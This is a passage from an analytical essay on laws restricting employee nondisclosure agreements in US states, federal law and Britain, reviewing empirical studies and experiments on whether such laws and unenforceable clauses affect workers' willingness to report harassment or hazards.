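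Washington's law is probably the strictest for employers. An employer violates it merely by asking an employee to sign a forbidden clause, and the employee can sue for actual damages or $10,000, whichever is more. If 500 employees signed, the employer could owe at least $5 million, whereas Foot Locker paid the SEC about $1,000 for each agreement. The law also voided older clauses that employees had signed at hiring or during employment, but not those in existing settlements.

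### The federal law and the Weinstein settlements

The Speak Out Act of December 2022 applies nationwide, but it is much narrower. It prevents courts from enforcing a nondisclosure or nondisparagement clause in a sexual harassment or assault dispute if the parties agreed to the clause before the dispute arose. It would therefore have helped a Weinstein Company employee who had signed only the staff NDA, but not the women who settled with Weinstein, because they signed after their disputes arose.

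Two of Arnow-Richman's co-authors, Gretchen Carlson and Julie Roginsky, campaigned for the Act. Earlier that year, their joint paper had called for a broader federal ban on secrecy imposed by employers, covering pay, discrimination, and workplace health and safety as well as harassment. The Act also lacks two provisions that make some of the state laws stronger: penalties for employers who keep using the clauses, and a requirement that employers tell employees the clauses are unenforceable. Someone who has never heard of the Act may therefore stay silent.

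### Britain's new rules

Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer that would stop the worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination. It protects witnesses as well as victims, and it covers statements about the employer's response to an allegation. Such statements are useful to outsiders, who may learn more about future risk from an employer's decision to ignore complaints than from a single incident.

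The provision was not yet in force in early December 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026) had listed the necessary regulations among its measures for 2027, and Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* gives September 2027 as the start date. But on 24 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham brought the change forward to January 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026). The UK government's factsheet *Non-Disclosure Agreements* states that the change will apply only to agreements made after it takes effect.

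The Act also lets ministers exempt "excepted agreements", in which a worker validly agrees to confidentiality. Ministers consulted on the conditions for these agreements from April to July 2026. The November announcement did not mention the conditions, so it is unclear whether workers will be able to make such agreements from January.

A separate change, also due in January, will let victims of crime speak to anyone about the crime, including the media. The government plans to set out next steps in 2027 for people outside ordinary employment, such as freelancers.

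Britain's employment provision voids the clause but sets no fine for using it. However, lawyers who draft abusive agreements face professional discipline. *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals* (So, 2026) quotes the head of the solicitors' regulator for England and Wales as warning that a client's interests never justify silencing people with a legitimate issue to raise. It also quotes Georgina Calvert-Lee, an employment barrister who still sees "over-reaching NDAs" in settlements. Discipline could be useful because one law firm may draft agreements for many employers.

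### Whether victims should be able to choose silence

Some victims want privacy, and offering to stay silent can get victims a larger settlement. A ban on secrecy takes that choice away from the people the law is meant to protect.

The main objection is that a victim's consent to secrecy does not protect the next victim. It is also hard to tell whether the victim really chose secrecy. An employer can make a good settlement conditional on it, and the victim can then sign a statement that they preferred secrecy, which might be true given the alternatives.

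The British consultation proposed several safeguards against pressure:

- The worker would get independent written advice and then state a preference for confidentiality in writing.
- The agreement could cover only incidents that had already happened or allegedly happened.
- The worker would receive a written copy and have 14 days to withdraw without penalty.

It also considered forbidding employers to suggest confidentiality at all. This would make it harder for employers to pressure workers, but a passing remark by a human resources officer might then invalidate an agreement that the worker later wanted. Some workers might also never learn that confidentiality was an option. The ban would probably be hard to enforce, since these conversations often happen in private.

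Similarly, few workers will use the right to withdraw from a silence clause if they must also give up the settlement money. The UK government acknowledged this problem and asked whether the right should apply to the confidentiality terms alone. A two-week waiting period is also impractical for parties who settle just before a hearing, because they need to know whether the deal will hold. In a survey of 500 human resources professionals that the consultation cites, about 24% of employment claims settled the day before the hearing.

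Time limits would let the facts come out eventually. The consultation mentioned a possible maximum of three years, but noted that some workers want permanent confidentiality and that employers might pay less for a temporary promise. Three years would also be a long time for new colleagues to work with a harasser without any warning.

Other laws avoid some of these problems by protecting privacy without binding the victim to silence. New Jersey lets victims stay quiet and speak later if they change their minds. California lets them keep secret their identity and any facts that would reveal it, but not the rest. This seems a good compromise where the facts do not identify the victim, but in a small office they often will, and the exception could then hide nearly everything. Washington does not let victims sign away the right to speak, which protects future victims best but does the least for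 victims who want a binding promise of secrecy.

Prince Edward Island's law allows a confidentiality agreement only if the victim wants it, its duration is limited, and it does not harm the public interest or a third party's health or safety. The law is unusual because the victim's consent is not enough if other people remain in danger. But the parties have to judge that danger when they sign, and the employer may be the only one who knows about earlier complaints.

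### A harassment complaint and an unsafe pump

Suppose the pump engineer is sexually harassed by a manager and wants to tell a journalist. If the engineer signed only the broad clause at hiring, the Speak Out Act should make that clause unenforceable anywhere in the United States, provided the alleged conduct broke the law. Several of the state laws would help too. In Britain, the new rules would cover the same clause if the engineer signed it after the rules took effect.

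If the engineer then settles the complaint and promises silence, whether the engineer could still speak depends on the state. In Washington and New Jersey the engineer could. In California it would depend mainly on whether the engineer had filed a claim outside the company. New York and Illinois would enforce a promise that met their conditions, and the Speak Out Act would not apply.

Now suppose that the engineer wants to tell the journalist about the double dose instead. Assume that the fault arises from a combination of settings that no safety rule covers, and that the company has broken no other law. The results are very different:

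| Law | Does it protect the warning about the pump? |
|---|---|
| California | No, unless the engineer reasonably believes that the conduct is unlawful |
| New Jersey, New York and the Speak Out Act | No, because the subject is not harassment or discrimination |
| Illinois | No, because a danger to patients is not in itself a breach of employment law |
| Washington | Doubtful |
| Britain's harassment rules | No |

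The engineer's best chance is to argue, under Washington's reference to a "clear mandate of public policy," that the state has a policy of protecting patients from dangerous devices. But Washington courts generally look for such policies in existing law, including statutes and earlier rulings, so this argument would be hard to make about a hazard that lawmakers have not yet considered. The statute is also mainly about conduct at work or between employers and employees. An engineer facing an expensive lawsuit could not safely rely on it.

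California's test may protect an engineer who reasonably but mistakenly thinks that the fault breaks a safety rule, although a court might question whether a faulty product is an unlawful act "in the workplace". A colleague who knows that no safety rule applies cannot make that argument, even though the danger to patients is the same. SB 331 also expressly lets employers protect confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace.

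Outside these statutes, the engineer would have to rely on ordinary contract law and any applicable whistleblower protections. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* describes confidentiality agreements as presumptively valid and argues that courts generally examine them less closely than agreements not to work for a competitor. British whistleblowing law, discussed in a later section, can protect some warnings about danger even when nobody has broken the law.

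The argument for letting victims choose confidentiality is also much weaker in the pump case. The test results do not expose the engineer's private life, and the patients at risk have not agreed to keep them secret. Trade secrets and the risk of helping attackers may justify limiting which details the engineer publishes, but they do not justify letting the engineer sell a promise to warn nobody.

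## Studies of what changed when the law changed

Researchers cannot tell from contracts and enforcement orders how many people would have spoken if they had not signed such agreements. In 2019 Hoffman and Lampmann wrote that the ideal test would be a legal system that stopped enforcing these contracts, and that none was available. The state laws passed after #MeToo came close to this test, because they freed some workers to speak while similar workers in other states gained no new protection.

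### How the comparison works

Suppose that workers in one state file 20 safety complaints per 10,000 workers in the year before it restricts NDAs, and 26 in the year after. The law may not explain the rise, since a national scandal could have had the same effect. Researchers therefore look at a similar state that passed no law:

| Safety complaints per 10,000 workers (invented) | Before | After | Change |
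|---|---|---|---|
| State that restricted NDAs | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| State that did not | 18 | 20 | +2 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, so the estimated effect of the law is four complaints. The two states can start at different levels, but the method assumes that complaints would have risen by two in both without the law. Researchers cannot observe that directly, so they check whether complaints in the two states moved in parallel in earlier years.

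The method cannot separate the effects of two changes that happen in the same place at the same time. If the first state also raised its fines for retaliation that year, the four complaints are the combined effect of both changes. Comparing industries can help. Suppose the figures above come from an industry where most workers sign NDAs, and the same calculation gives one complaint in an industry where few do. Subtracting that one from the four leaves three complaints that are harder to attribute to anything except NDAs. Economists call this a triple difference.

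### Employer reviews in three states

Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied reviews on Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees rate their employers anonymously. Each review has a star rating and separate fields for pros, cons and advice to management. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in January 2020, stopped employers from using employment contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work. The researchers compared millions of reviews from these states with reviews from states whose laws had not changed. They also compared industries where NDAs are more and less common, since NDAs cover 70% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services but 41% in construction.

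The Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works, says in its summary of the 2026 PNAS paper that average ratings fell by about 6%, or about a fifth of a star for an employer that had 3.5 stars. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The cons section grew about 8% longer while the pros section stayed the same length, and advice to management rose by 6%. The earlier 2022 draft reported a fall in ratings of about 5% and a 22% rise in descriptions of harassment and bullying.

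Ratings fell mostly at employers whose ratings were already low, so the gap in ratings between good and bad employers widened, as the authors' theory of reputation predicts. This part of the evidence is less certain. In the 2022 draft, the standard deviation of ratings across firms in the same market rose by 3% and the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles rose by 13%, but the authors described these results as somewhat noisy.

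Glassdoor lets reviewers leave out details about themselves, such as their job title. The 2022 draft also found that reviewers became 20% less likely to hide such details, with a larger fall for reviews that were especially negative or mentioned harassment. This happened even though there were more negative reviews, whose writers usually leave out more. It may be the paper's most telling result, because a rise in public anger could explain more complaints but would not obviously make people more willing to be recognised.

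Sockin and colleagues interpret the changes as more reporting of bad experiences, not more bad experiences. The results mostly held when they used other measures of NDA use, other comparison states and other weightings of the data. They also checked whether employers had posted fake praise for themselves or fake criticism of rivals, and whether differences in wage growth could explain the results. In another check, they avoided using states that had already changed their law as the comparison for states that changed it later.

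### Other things that changed at the same time

All three laws also strengthened protection against retaliation. A New Jersey worker who became more willing to complain in 2019 may have worried less about being sued over an NDA, or less about losing their job. The larger effects in industries with many NDAs suggest that the contracts mattered, because retaliation is possible in every industry. But those industries differ in other ways. For example, office workers may have followed the debate about harassment more closely than construction workers.

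#MeToo itself is a more obvious rival explanation. The movement was national, so the comparison removes its effect only if it was equally strong in every state. California, where much of the film industry is based, may well have felt it more. The Weinstein scandal, more than a year before the first of these laws took effect, had a similar effect on reviews, but it faded. News coverage of NDAs then peaked just before and during the passage of the laws, and the 2022 draft attributes 20% to 30% of the effects on ratings and hiding to this publicity. A similar law passed quietly might therefore achieve less.

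California's law applied to NDAs that workers had already signed. The laws in New Jersey and Illinois did not, so many workers there were still bound by older contracts when they wrote their reviews. If the contract's legal force mattered most, the effect should be larger in California. Publicity or protection against retaliation would better explain an equally large effect in the other two states.

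The pandemic is another problem, especially for Illinois, whose law took effect only about two months before workplaces began to close. California and New Jersey had most of a normal year under their new laws. The laws probably led workers to share more bad news, and the contracts probably explain a good part of the increase, though how much is uncertain.

### What reached the newspapers

Reviews mostly inform job seekers, while investors and the public are more likely to hear of a danger from a journalist. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) counted business-press articles from 2018 to 2021 about companies headquartered in the same three states and compared them with articles about companies based elsewhere.

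News coverage of the affected companies increased. The extra articles dealt with legal issues, corporate social responsibility and crime, and the researchers found no change in financial news. This pattern fits the laws, which let people talk about misconduct but still allowed employers to protect trade secrets and other business information. Negative non-financial articles became more common, but positive ones did not. Investors also reacted more strongly than before to articles about these companies, particularly negative ones, which suggests that the articles contained new information.

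Holstead and colleagues then searched the articles for signs that journalists had talked to insiders. Articles citing employees or anonymous sources became more common for the affected companies, again mainly in stories about legal issues. So did articles mentioning regulatory investigations or lawsuits. This is the best evidence that the laws affected disclosure to the public, although an anonymous source may not be an employee, and journalists may have started asking more questions at the same time.

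The study has two weaknesses. It assigns each company to the state of its headquarters, although a Californian company may employ most of its staff elsewhere. This probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. The study also has only one year of data from before the first law, so it can barely test whether coverage of the two groups had been moving in parallel. Different trends could bias the result in either direction, and California's large technology companies were attracting more scrutiny in these years anyway. Comparing companies within the same industry removes some of that problem, but perhaps not all of it.

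Information may also have moved more freely inside companies. Friebel, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Workplace Harassment Risk, Non-disclosure Agreements, and Information Flow*, found that after states limited NDAs in harassment cases, legal trading by corporate insiders became more profitable and less frequent. They argue that employees exchanged information more easily once they had less to fear from social contact at work. This evidence is very indirect, and trading profits are a poor measure of whether an engineer would tell a manager about a fault.

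### Whether bans on secret settlements hurt victims

Critics of the laws predict that employers who cannot buy silence will pay victims less or refuse to settle. *The Impact of Banning Confidential Settlements on Discrimination Dispute Resolution* (Bullock and Hersch, 2024) uses a model to explain how this could happen. Suppose an employer expects a trial to cost $200,000 in damages, $100,000 in legal fees and $150,000 in bad publicity. It would pay up to $450,000 for a settlement that keeps everything secret. If the victim could speak after settling, and the harm to the employer's reputation would cost $100,000, the employer would pay at most $350,000.

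A victim who expects $200,000 from a trial, less $60,000 in costs, would accept anything above $140,000, so the two sides can still settle under a ban on nondisclosure terms, though probably for less. A ban would prevent a settlement only where the gap between the least the victim would accept and the most the defendant would pay was already narrow. Data are needed to show how often that happens.

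Bullock and Hersch studied New Mexico because it restricted secrecy in settlements without passing other measures at the same time. They compared it with neighbouring Colorado, and separately with all the states without such a ban. Harassment claims in federal court rose by 0.7 to 1.8 a month, or 12% to 30%. In the comparison with Colorado, the share of these claims that settled fell by 14 percentage points. The share of employment claims that settled in private arbitration fell by 34 points.

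A lower settlement rate need not mean fewer settlements if more people file claims, so this result supports the critics less than it first appears to. The average state had six harassment claims a month in federal court, and 68% of them, about 4.1, settled. With 1.8 more claims and a settlement rate 14 points lower, about 4.2 would settle. Bullock and Hersch's own rough calculation gives a less favourable figure of 3.2, but they assume a much larger drop in the rate, to 41%. The court data also leave out anyone who would previously have settled in private and now gets nothing.

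The estimates are fragile. New Mexico's law took effect in May 2020, so almost everything after the change also happened after the pandemic began. Because only one state in the comparison had the new law, anything else unusual in New Mexico would look like an effect of the law. The samples are also small. The comparison of arbitration outcomes used 85 cases from the two states combined, and the arbitration association recorded only four employment claims from New Mexico in 2019. The researchers also found that the share of harassment claims that plaintiffs won fell by five points, but plaintiffs win only about 1% of such claims overall, so a handful of judgments could produce that result.

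A much larger study found little change. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 250,000 cases filed in the Los Angeles County Superior Court before and after California's 2018 law on settlements. Filings did not sharply rise or fall, and cases still settled. *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026), a Stanford Law School policy brief on the same research, reports a modest drop in filings, a small rise in cases that lasted more than 18 months, and a small drop in docket activity.

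The two studies are hard to reconcile. New Mexico lets victims ask for secrecy, and Stanford Law School thinks this exception makes such a law nearly worthless. California does not allow that choice for the facts of a filed claim. Its stricter law should have disrupted settlements more, but the larger effects appeared in New Mexico. Chance or the pandemic seems more likely than the law to explain the New Mexico effects, so the Los Angeles result deserves more weight.

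The study doesn't settle whether California's ban left victims better or worse off. Filings dropped a little, which could mean that more employers escaped the ban by settling before victims filed a claim, or that some victims gave up. Court records don't show which explanation is right, and they rarely show what anyone was paid. For evidence on payments, the researchers relied on interviews with about two dozen practitioners. Only one lawyer thought the law had weakened plaintiffs in negotiations, and only in about 10% of cases.

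Engstrom and colleagues think the most plausible reason for the lack of disruption is that California still lets the parties hide the settlement amount and the victim's identity. Employers worry that publishing an amount would attract similar demands, and victims may be content with the freedom to talk about the facts. Some employers may also ignore the law. *Breaking The Silence*, Gough's interview study of New Jersey's law, quotes a business owner who had never heard of the ban and a defence lawyer who said it had "virtually no effect" on reaching settlements. A campaign group hosts the study.

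Victims also stand to gain or lose more than money. People who had been bound by NDAs described isolation, trouble finding work and years of worrying about a lawsuit. Engstrom and colleagues found that some saw the California law as a great relief. Court records don't show this benefit, so a study that finds no change in litigation may miss a real improvement in victims' lives.

Laws that limit secrecy about harassment claims may also harm women who have no complaint. Chen and colleagues found that the 8% drop in startups' hiring of women was concentrated among junior women and in small or male-dominated startups. Once these employers could no longer keep harassment claims quiet, they may have seen young women as a legal risk. If so, enforcing the law against hiring discrimination more strongly would be a better response than restoring secrecy. The result is also specific to harassment, because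 employers have no comparable way to avoid hiring people who might later report a hazard such as a faulty pump.

### Safety complaints, inspections and injuries

Reports of unsafe workplaces are the outcome in this research closest to a warning about a physical hazard. The 2022 draft by Sockin and colleagues reported evidence consistent with a rise in complaints to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and to the agency that handles discrimination claims. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found that workplaces in states that restricted NDAs had significantly more OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

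An inspection is stronger evidence than a bad review, because it means someone took a concern to an agency, which acted on it. The result also suggests that the laws affected reports to regulators. Before the laws, some workers may have kept quiet because of clauses that courts would not have enforced against them. But safety complaints surged everywhere in 2020 as workers worried about infection. If the states with new laws had worse early outbreaks or more anxious workers, inspections there would have risen anyway.

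*Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* examined whether workplaces became safer after states restricted NDAs. It counted 13 states that did so between 2018 and 2020, and compared workplaces of the same company in different states. After the laws, recorded injuries fell by about 6% relative to the company's workplaces in other states, and safety violations also fell. The researchers argue that employers who can no longer hide bad conditions have more reason to fix them.

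Comparing sites of the same company controls for anything that affects the whole company, such as a new chief executive or a national safety campaign. But the same research found that total hours worked fell by nearly 4%, and people who work fewer hours have fewer accidents even if the work is just as dangerous. Injuries per hour fell by only about 2.5%, which could easily be due to chance.

The researchers treat shorter hours as a sign of better working conditions, but the pandemic could also explain them, since several of the 13 states, including California and New York, had long closures. The researchers repeated one of their tests without data from 2020, and another using only counties on either side of a state border. Both tests concerned how quickly employers filled vacancies, which improved by about 2%, or less than a day, and neither addressed injuries.

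The list of laws also raises doubts, because many of the 13 dealt mainly with sexual harassment, and it is not obvious why they would prevent injuries. Stanford Law School says Arizona's law voids an NDA only when a government is a party, but the main sample in the injury research is listed companies. If a law that barely applies to an employer seems to improve safety there, something else is probably responsible. Publicity about NDAs might have made workers bolder in general, but that would be an effect of the debate more than of the law.

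More public disclosure may even reduce reports to regulators. Koenraadt, Raghunandan and Ruchti (2025), as summarised in *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, found that Glassdoor reviews about safety led to fewer OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers, and that employers did not improve their safety measures afterwards. Some workers apparently wrote reviews instead of filing complaints. A review can warn job applicants but does not oblige an employer to fix a hazard, so more negative reviews do not necessarily mean safer workplaces.

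### Job loss, rewards and lawsuits

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied whether the fear of losing a job deters workers from reporting hazards. American states pay unemployment benefits at different rates and raise them at different times. When benefits rose, making job loss less costly, workers filed more complaints about workplace safety. Their contracts had not changed, which suggests that many people who could legally speak had kept quiet because they could not afford to lose their jobs.

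If more generous unemployment benefits are enough to increase safety complaints, the stronger protection against retaliation in the three state laws could also have increased them, even without the restrictions on NDAs. Unemployment benefits replace only part of a worker's wages for a limited time, so even a modest reduction in the cost of retaliation seems to matter. The same payments would matter much less to an employee with a large amount of company equity at risk.

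The effect of the SEC's rewards is hard to study because they began nationwide. Researchers have therefore turned to the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that stronger financial incentives led to more of these lawsuits. It also found that the government investigated the cases for longer and joined a larger share of them, and that a larger share ended in settlements. If the money had mainly attracted baseless claims, the share the government joined should have fallen.

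*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed many of the frauds, while investors, auditors and the SEC played a smaller part than one might expect. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and the False Claims Act often applies, compared with 14% in other industries.

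That gap is suggestive, but healthcare differs from other industries in many ways besides the reward. For example, nurses and billing clerks may see more evidence of fraud. The study also covers only discovered frauds, so it doesn't show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet. Of the employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

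Lawmakers can also reduce the deterrent effect of lawsuits without regulating contracts. Some states have laws that let a judge quickly dismiss a suit brought to punish someone for speaking on a matter of public interest. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* cites a finding by Böke and colleagues (2025) that such laws led employees to publish more credible negative information about their workplaces. These laws do not void NDAs, but they make some lawsuits cheaper to defend against, and that alone seems to affect what people are willing to say.

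These studies suggest that contracts are one of several deterrents to reporting dangers, and that removing one leaves the others in place. A worker who no longer fears a lawsuit may still fear dismissal. None of the studies compares the deterrents directly, for example by measuring how many more people would report if a state voided their NDAs than if it raised their unemployment benefits. Lawmakers therefore have some evidence that each measure helps, but little basis for choosing between them.

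### From workplace complaints to public hazards

The laws in these studies mostly protected speech about unlawful treatment of workers, so researchers could not measure how many people would warn the public about a lawful but dangerous product if the law let them. Holstead and colleagues found no change in financial news, which suggests that the effects may not extend far beyond the subjects a law protects. An AI developer's employee who wants to describe a dangerous capability would gain little from a similar law, even if it worked as intended.

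Fewer people also tend to know about a public hazard than about bad working conditions. Hundreds of employees may know that a manager bullies people, and any of them could have written an anonymous review. Perhaps five engineers have seen the pump's test results, so the company could soon work out who had talked. Holstead and colleagues found that the increase in news came from companies with larger workforces, where it is harder to identify a source. A law that makes employees more willing to talk when many others could have been the source may do much less for a small technical team.

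However, a single warning about a physical hazard can be enough. Suppose each of the five engineers independently has a 2% chance of speaking. The chance that at least one speaks is then about 10%. If a law raises each engineer's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one warning rises to about 14%. An effect that looks negligible in a study of individual workers could therefore matter a great deal to patients.

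Illinois may soon provide a better test, because its law now also covers breaches of workplace safety rules. Researchers could compare safety complaints, inspections and injuries per hour worked in Illinois with those in neighbouring states, over a period that excludes the pandemic and the first years of #MeToo. They would still be studying danger to workers and breaches of existing law, but these outcomes are much closer to hazard warnings than star ratings are.

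## Surveys and experiments on whether unenforceable clauses still deter

Critics argue that silence clauses deter people even when no court would enforce them, because many who sign never learn that the clauses are void. If so, voiding the worst clauses but leaving them in the contracts may not be enough. Researchers have tested this claim mainly on noncompetes, which forbid someone to join a rival after leaving a job, and on apartment leases. Void terms in both seem to affect what people do or say they would do. Telling people what the law says removed most of the effect in the lease experiments, but apparently less of it for noncompetes.

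### How many people have signed

Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi (2024), in *Employment restrictions on resource transferability and value appropriation from employees*, used surveys of workers and firms to study NDAs, noncompetes, and promises not to solicit a former employer's clients or recruit its staff. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* draws on their work to estimate that about 57% of American employees definitely or probably had an NDA in 2017, and that 88% of firms used NDAs for at least some staff. Arnow-Richman and colleagues cite a higher figure for employees in computer and mathematical work, the jobs closest to AI development, where 73% had an NDA. According to *Building Human Capital*, 8.5% of employees did not know whether they had one.

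More recent research by Pennsylvania State University and the advocacy group Lift Our Voices found that about 45% of workers have an NDA, HR Dive reports. Only 22% were covered by noncompetes, which economists have studied much more. The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 people across two studies, including job seekers and employment lawyers. The samples differ, and the 57% includes people who only probably had an NDA, so the lower figure does not show that NDAs have become rarer.

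None of these figures measures how many people have signed a clause that would cover a warning of danger. The surveys count someone who promised only to protect source code the same as someone who signed a clause as broad as the Weinstein Company's. They may also miss some agreements because, as Arnow-Richman and colleagues point out, NDAs often forbid signers to reveal that the agreement exists.

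Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that firms tend to adopt either all four restrictions or only an NDA. A worker with a noncompete therefore usually has an NDA as well, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the noncompete.

### Noncompetes that no court would enforce

Some states, including California, generally refuse to enforce noncompetes, but employers there use them anyway. A national survey of about 11,500 people in the labour force found that workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and were more likely to avoid competitors when they did, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. These workers did not search less or receive fewer offers, but even where the clause was unenforceable, they frequently gave it as an important reason for turning down an offer from a competitor.

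Employers choose which workers to bind, so the difference in job changes could partly reflect the kind of people who get noncompetes. The workers' own explanations make it less likely that this selection explains the whole difference.

Unenforceable clauses seem to deter people in large part because people are mistaken about the law. Prescott and Starr (2024) found that employees tend to believe noncompetes are enforceable, including their own, even when they clearly are not. This belief made them think their employer was more likely to sue and probably led them to pass up better jobs.

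Prescott and Starr then told employees whether their noncompetes were enforceable. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2022), the earlier version of their article, reports that this changed what employees believed and what they expected to do. But an unenforceable noncompete still seemed to have some effect on whether they would take a new job. This could be rational, because an employer can sue over a void clause, and even a defendant who wins, like Loralynn Halferty, has to pay for a defense. Some people may also feel that they should keep a promise whatever the law says.

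*Clause and Effect*, a field experiment by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, gives better evidence about behaviour because it recorded real job moves. It covered about 14,000 offers of short-term contracts to freelance recruiters in finance. The researchers randomly removed the noncompete from some contracts and made it more prominent in others. Removing it increased moves between competing employers by 30% to 57%. This is the effect of having a noncompete at all, so it does not show how much the clause would still deter people if everyone knew it was void.

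Many recruiters in the experiment seemed unaware of the noncompete until the firm wrote to them after the job ended, so a silence clause that someone barely noticed when signing may likewise start to deter them only when the employer mentions it. The researchers also found no sign that removing the noncompete led to leaks of information, and could rule out even small effects. That weakens one common defence of noncompetes, but is less informative about NDAs, which are meant to prevent leaks directly.

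### Three experiments with a leaking roof

Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, tested how void terms in leases affect tenants. In the first experiment, 397 Massachusetts residents recruited online read and signed a lease for an imaginary apartment. One version said that the landlord was liable for damage caused by negligence. Another said that the landlord was not liable, a term that is void under Massachusetts law. A third did not mention liability. Participants then imagined that the landlord had ignored a leaking roof for two months and that rain had damaged their television, which would cost $200 to repair. They described in their own words what they would do.

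The third experiment used the same leases and story with 405 people. Furth-Matzkin told some of them that landlords must make such repairs and that no lease can remove a landlord's liability for failing to do so. The table shows how many people would pay for the television themselves without contacting the landlord.

| What the lease said | First experiment | Third experiment, not told the law | Third experiment, told the law |
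|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord is liable | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Nothing about liability | 16% | 13% | 3% |
| Landlord is not liable (void) | 23% | 22% | 5% |

Furth-Matzkin emphasises the difference between void and valid terms, which was roughly tenfold in the first experiment. The effect of adding a void term is better measured against a lease that omits the subject. That difference was only seven percentage points in the first experiment, which could easily be chance with about 130 people in each group, but a nine-point difference in the third makes chance less likely. A void term probably makes people give up more often, though many would give up without one because they do not know their rights.

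The void term had a larger effect on what people believed. In the second experiment, 105 people could earn a $2 bonus by correctly answering whether the landlord had to pay, and they could look up the answer. Of those whose lease did not mention liability, 72% answered correctly, compared with 32% of those who had read the void term.

Part of the reason is that the void term discouraged people from checking. Of those who read it, 57% searched online, compared with 91% of those whose lease left liability out. Even among people who searched, 52% of those with the void term got the answer right, compared with 73% of those without it. These groups were small. Also, 83% of the people who searched spent no more than ten minutes, and someone whose career was at stake would probably look harder.

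Telling people what the law was also made them more confident. The share of people with the void term who thought they would probably win in court rose from 25% to 74%, and the share who said they were likely to start legal proceedings rose from 35% to 53%. But the participants were imagining a dispute, and they received the explanation in a short survey at the moment they had to decide. Furth-Matzkin warns that people often fail to read or understand such explanations in real life. Furth-Matzkin also cites a study by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan in which people were reluctant to go to court over a clause even when told to assume its legal basis was questionable.

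People may also never read the void term. In earlier research described in Public Citizen's *Paper on the Use of Unenforceable Terms in Consumer Contracts*, Furth-Matzkin sampled 70 leases from the Boston area and surveyed 279 tenants. Of the leases, 73% had at least one unenforceable clause. About half of the tenants who had experienced a problem said it led them to look at their lease. Employees may likewise sign an NDA without reading it and open it years later, when they are deciding whether to speak.

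### What a saving sentence can correct

Many contracts follow a broad silence clause with a general saving sentence, such as this invented one:

> Nothing in this Agreement limits any right that the Employee cannot lawfully waive.

This would do little for the pump engineer from the earlier examples. An engineer who already knew which rights the law protects would not need the sentence, and one who did not know would learn nothing from it. Furth-Matzkin's explanation was much more specific. It described the landlord's duty and stated that no lease could remove the liability. A comparable sentence for the engineer might be:

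> You may send confidential test results to the medical device regulator without asking or telling us. The confidentiality clause does not apply if you do.

None of these experiments tested a general saving sentence, so its weakness is an inference, though one consistent with how void terms discourage people from checking the law. An employee who has just read "shall not disclose any non-public information to anyone" has little reason to suspect that a vague sentence on the last page changes what they may disclose. The SEC reached a similar view for legal reasons when it penalised Activision Blizzard despite a carve-out elsewhere in the agreement.

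The notices that the law already requires vary in how specific they are. California's required sentence about unlawful conduct is specific, but an employee worried about a lawful hazard could read it as requiring silence. If an employer gives notice of the federal trade secret immunity only by referring to a policy document, employees have to look up the policy, and fewer people took that kind of step after reading a void term.

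The timing of a notice probably matters as well. If departing employees first pay attention to their NDA when the company reminds them of it, that reminder is a good place to explain the exceptions. A notice at hiring may come years too early. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend workplace postings or annual written notices that employees must acknowledge.

The lease experiments also suggest that deleting a void clause does less than explaining the law. In the third experiment, 22% of people gave up with the void term, 13% with no term, and 5% with the void term and an explanation. If the same pattern held for silence clauses, a company that removed one without explanation would leave many employees still thinking they had to keep quiet. But the noncompete research suggests that an explanation alone does not always remove a clause's influence, so a company that wanted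 to free people to speak should both delete the clause and explain the law.

### From leases and noncompetes to warnings of danger

None of these experiments involved an NDA or a nondisparagement clause, though other experiments may have. The closest evidence on NDAs is still the research on state laws, which found that employer reviews became more negative and more candid after the clauses were made unenforceable. This counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that void clauses deter people as much as valid ones. Publicity and the notices that California required may have contributed to the change by telling workers about the new law.

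People who want to report a hazard have different incentives from tenants and job seekers. A tenant who gives up loses $200, and a worker who obeys a void noncompete loses a better job, so both have a financial reason to find out what the law says. An engineer who warns of a hazard would benefit strangers but gain nothing personally, and so may be less willing to check the law or run even a small risk of a lawsuit. A void clause could therefore deter the engineer more than the tenant or the worker.

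Other differences make void clauses less of a deterrent. Some people who would not argue over a television would feel obliged to speak up about a machine that could kill patients. Reporting under a false name, as Tyler Shultz did at Theranos, is also easier than working for a competitor in secret.

The most important difference is that the landlord's disclaimer was plainly void, whereas a silence clause often is not. The engineer could learn from an accurate notice that reporting suspected fraud to the SEC is safe. But the notice would also have to state that a court might enforce the clause if the engineer told a journalist about a lawful hazard. The lease and noncompete results therefore apply mostly to legally protected reports to agencies, and much less to public warnings.

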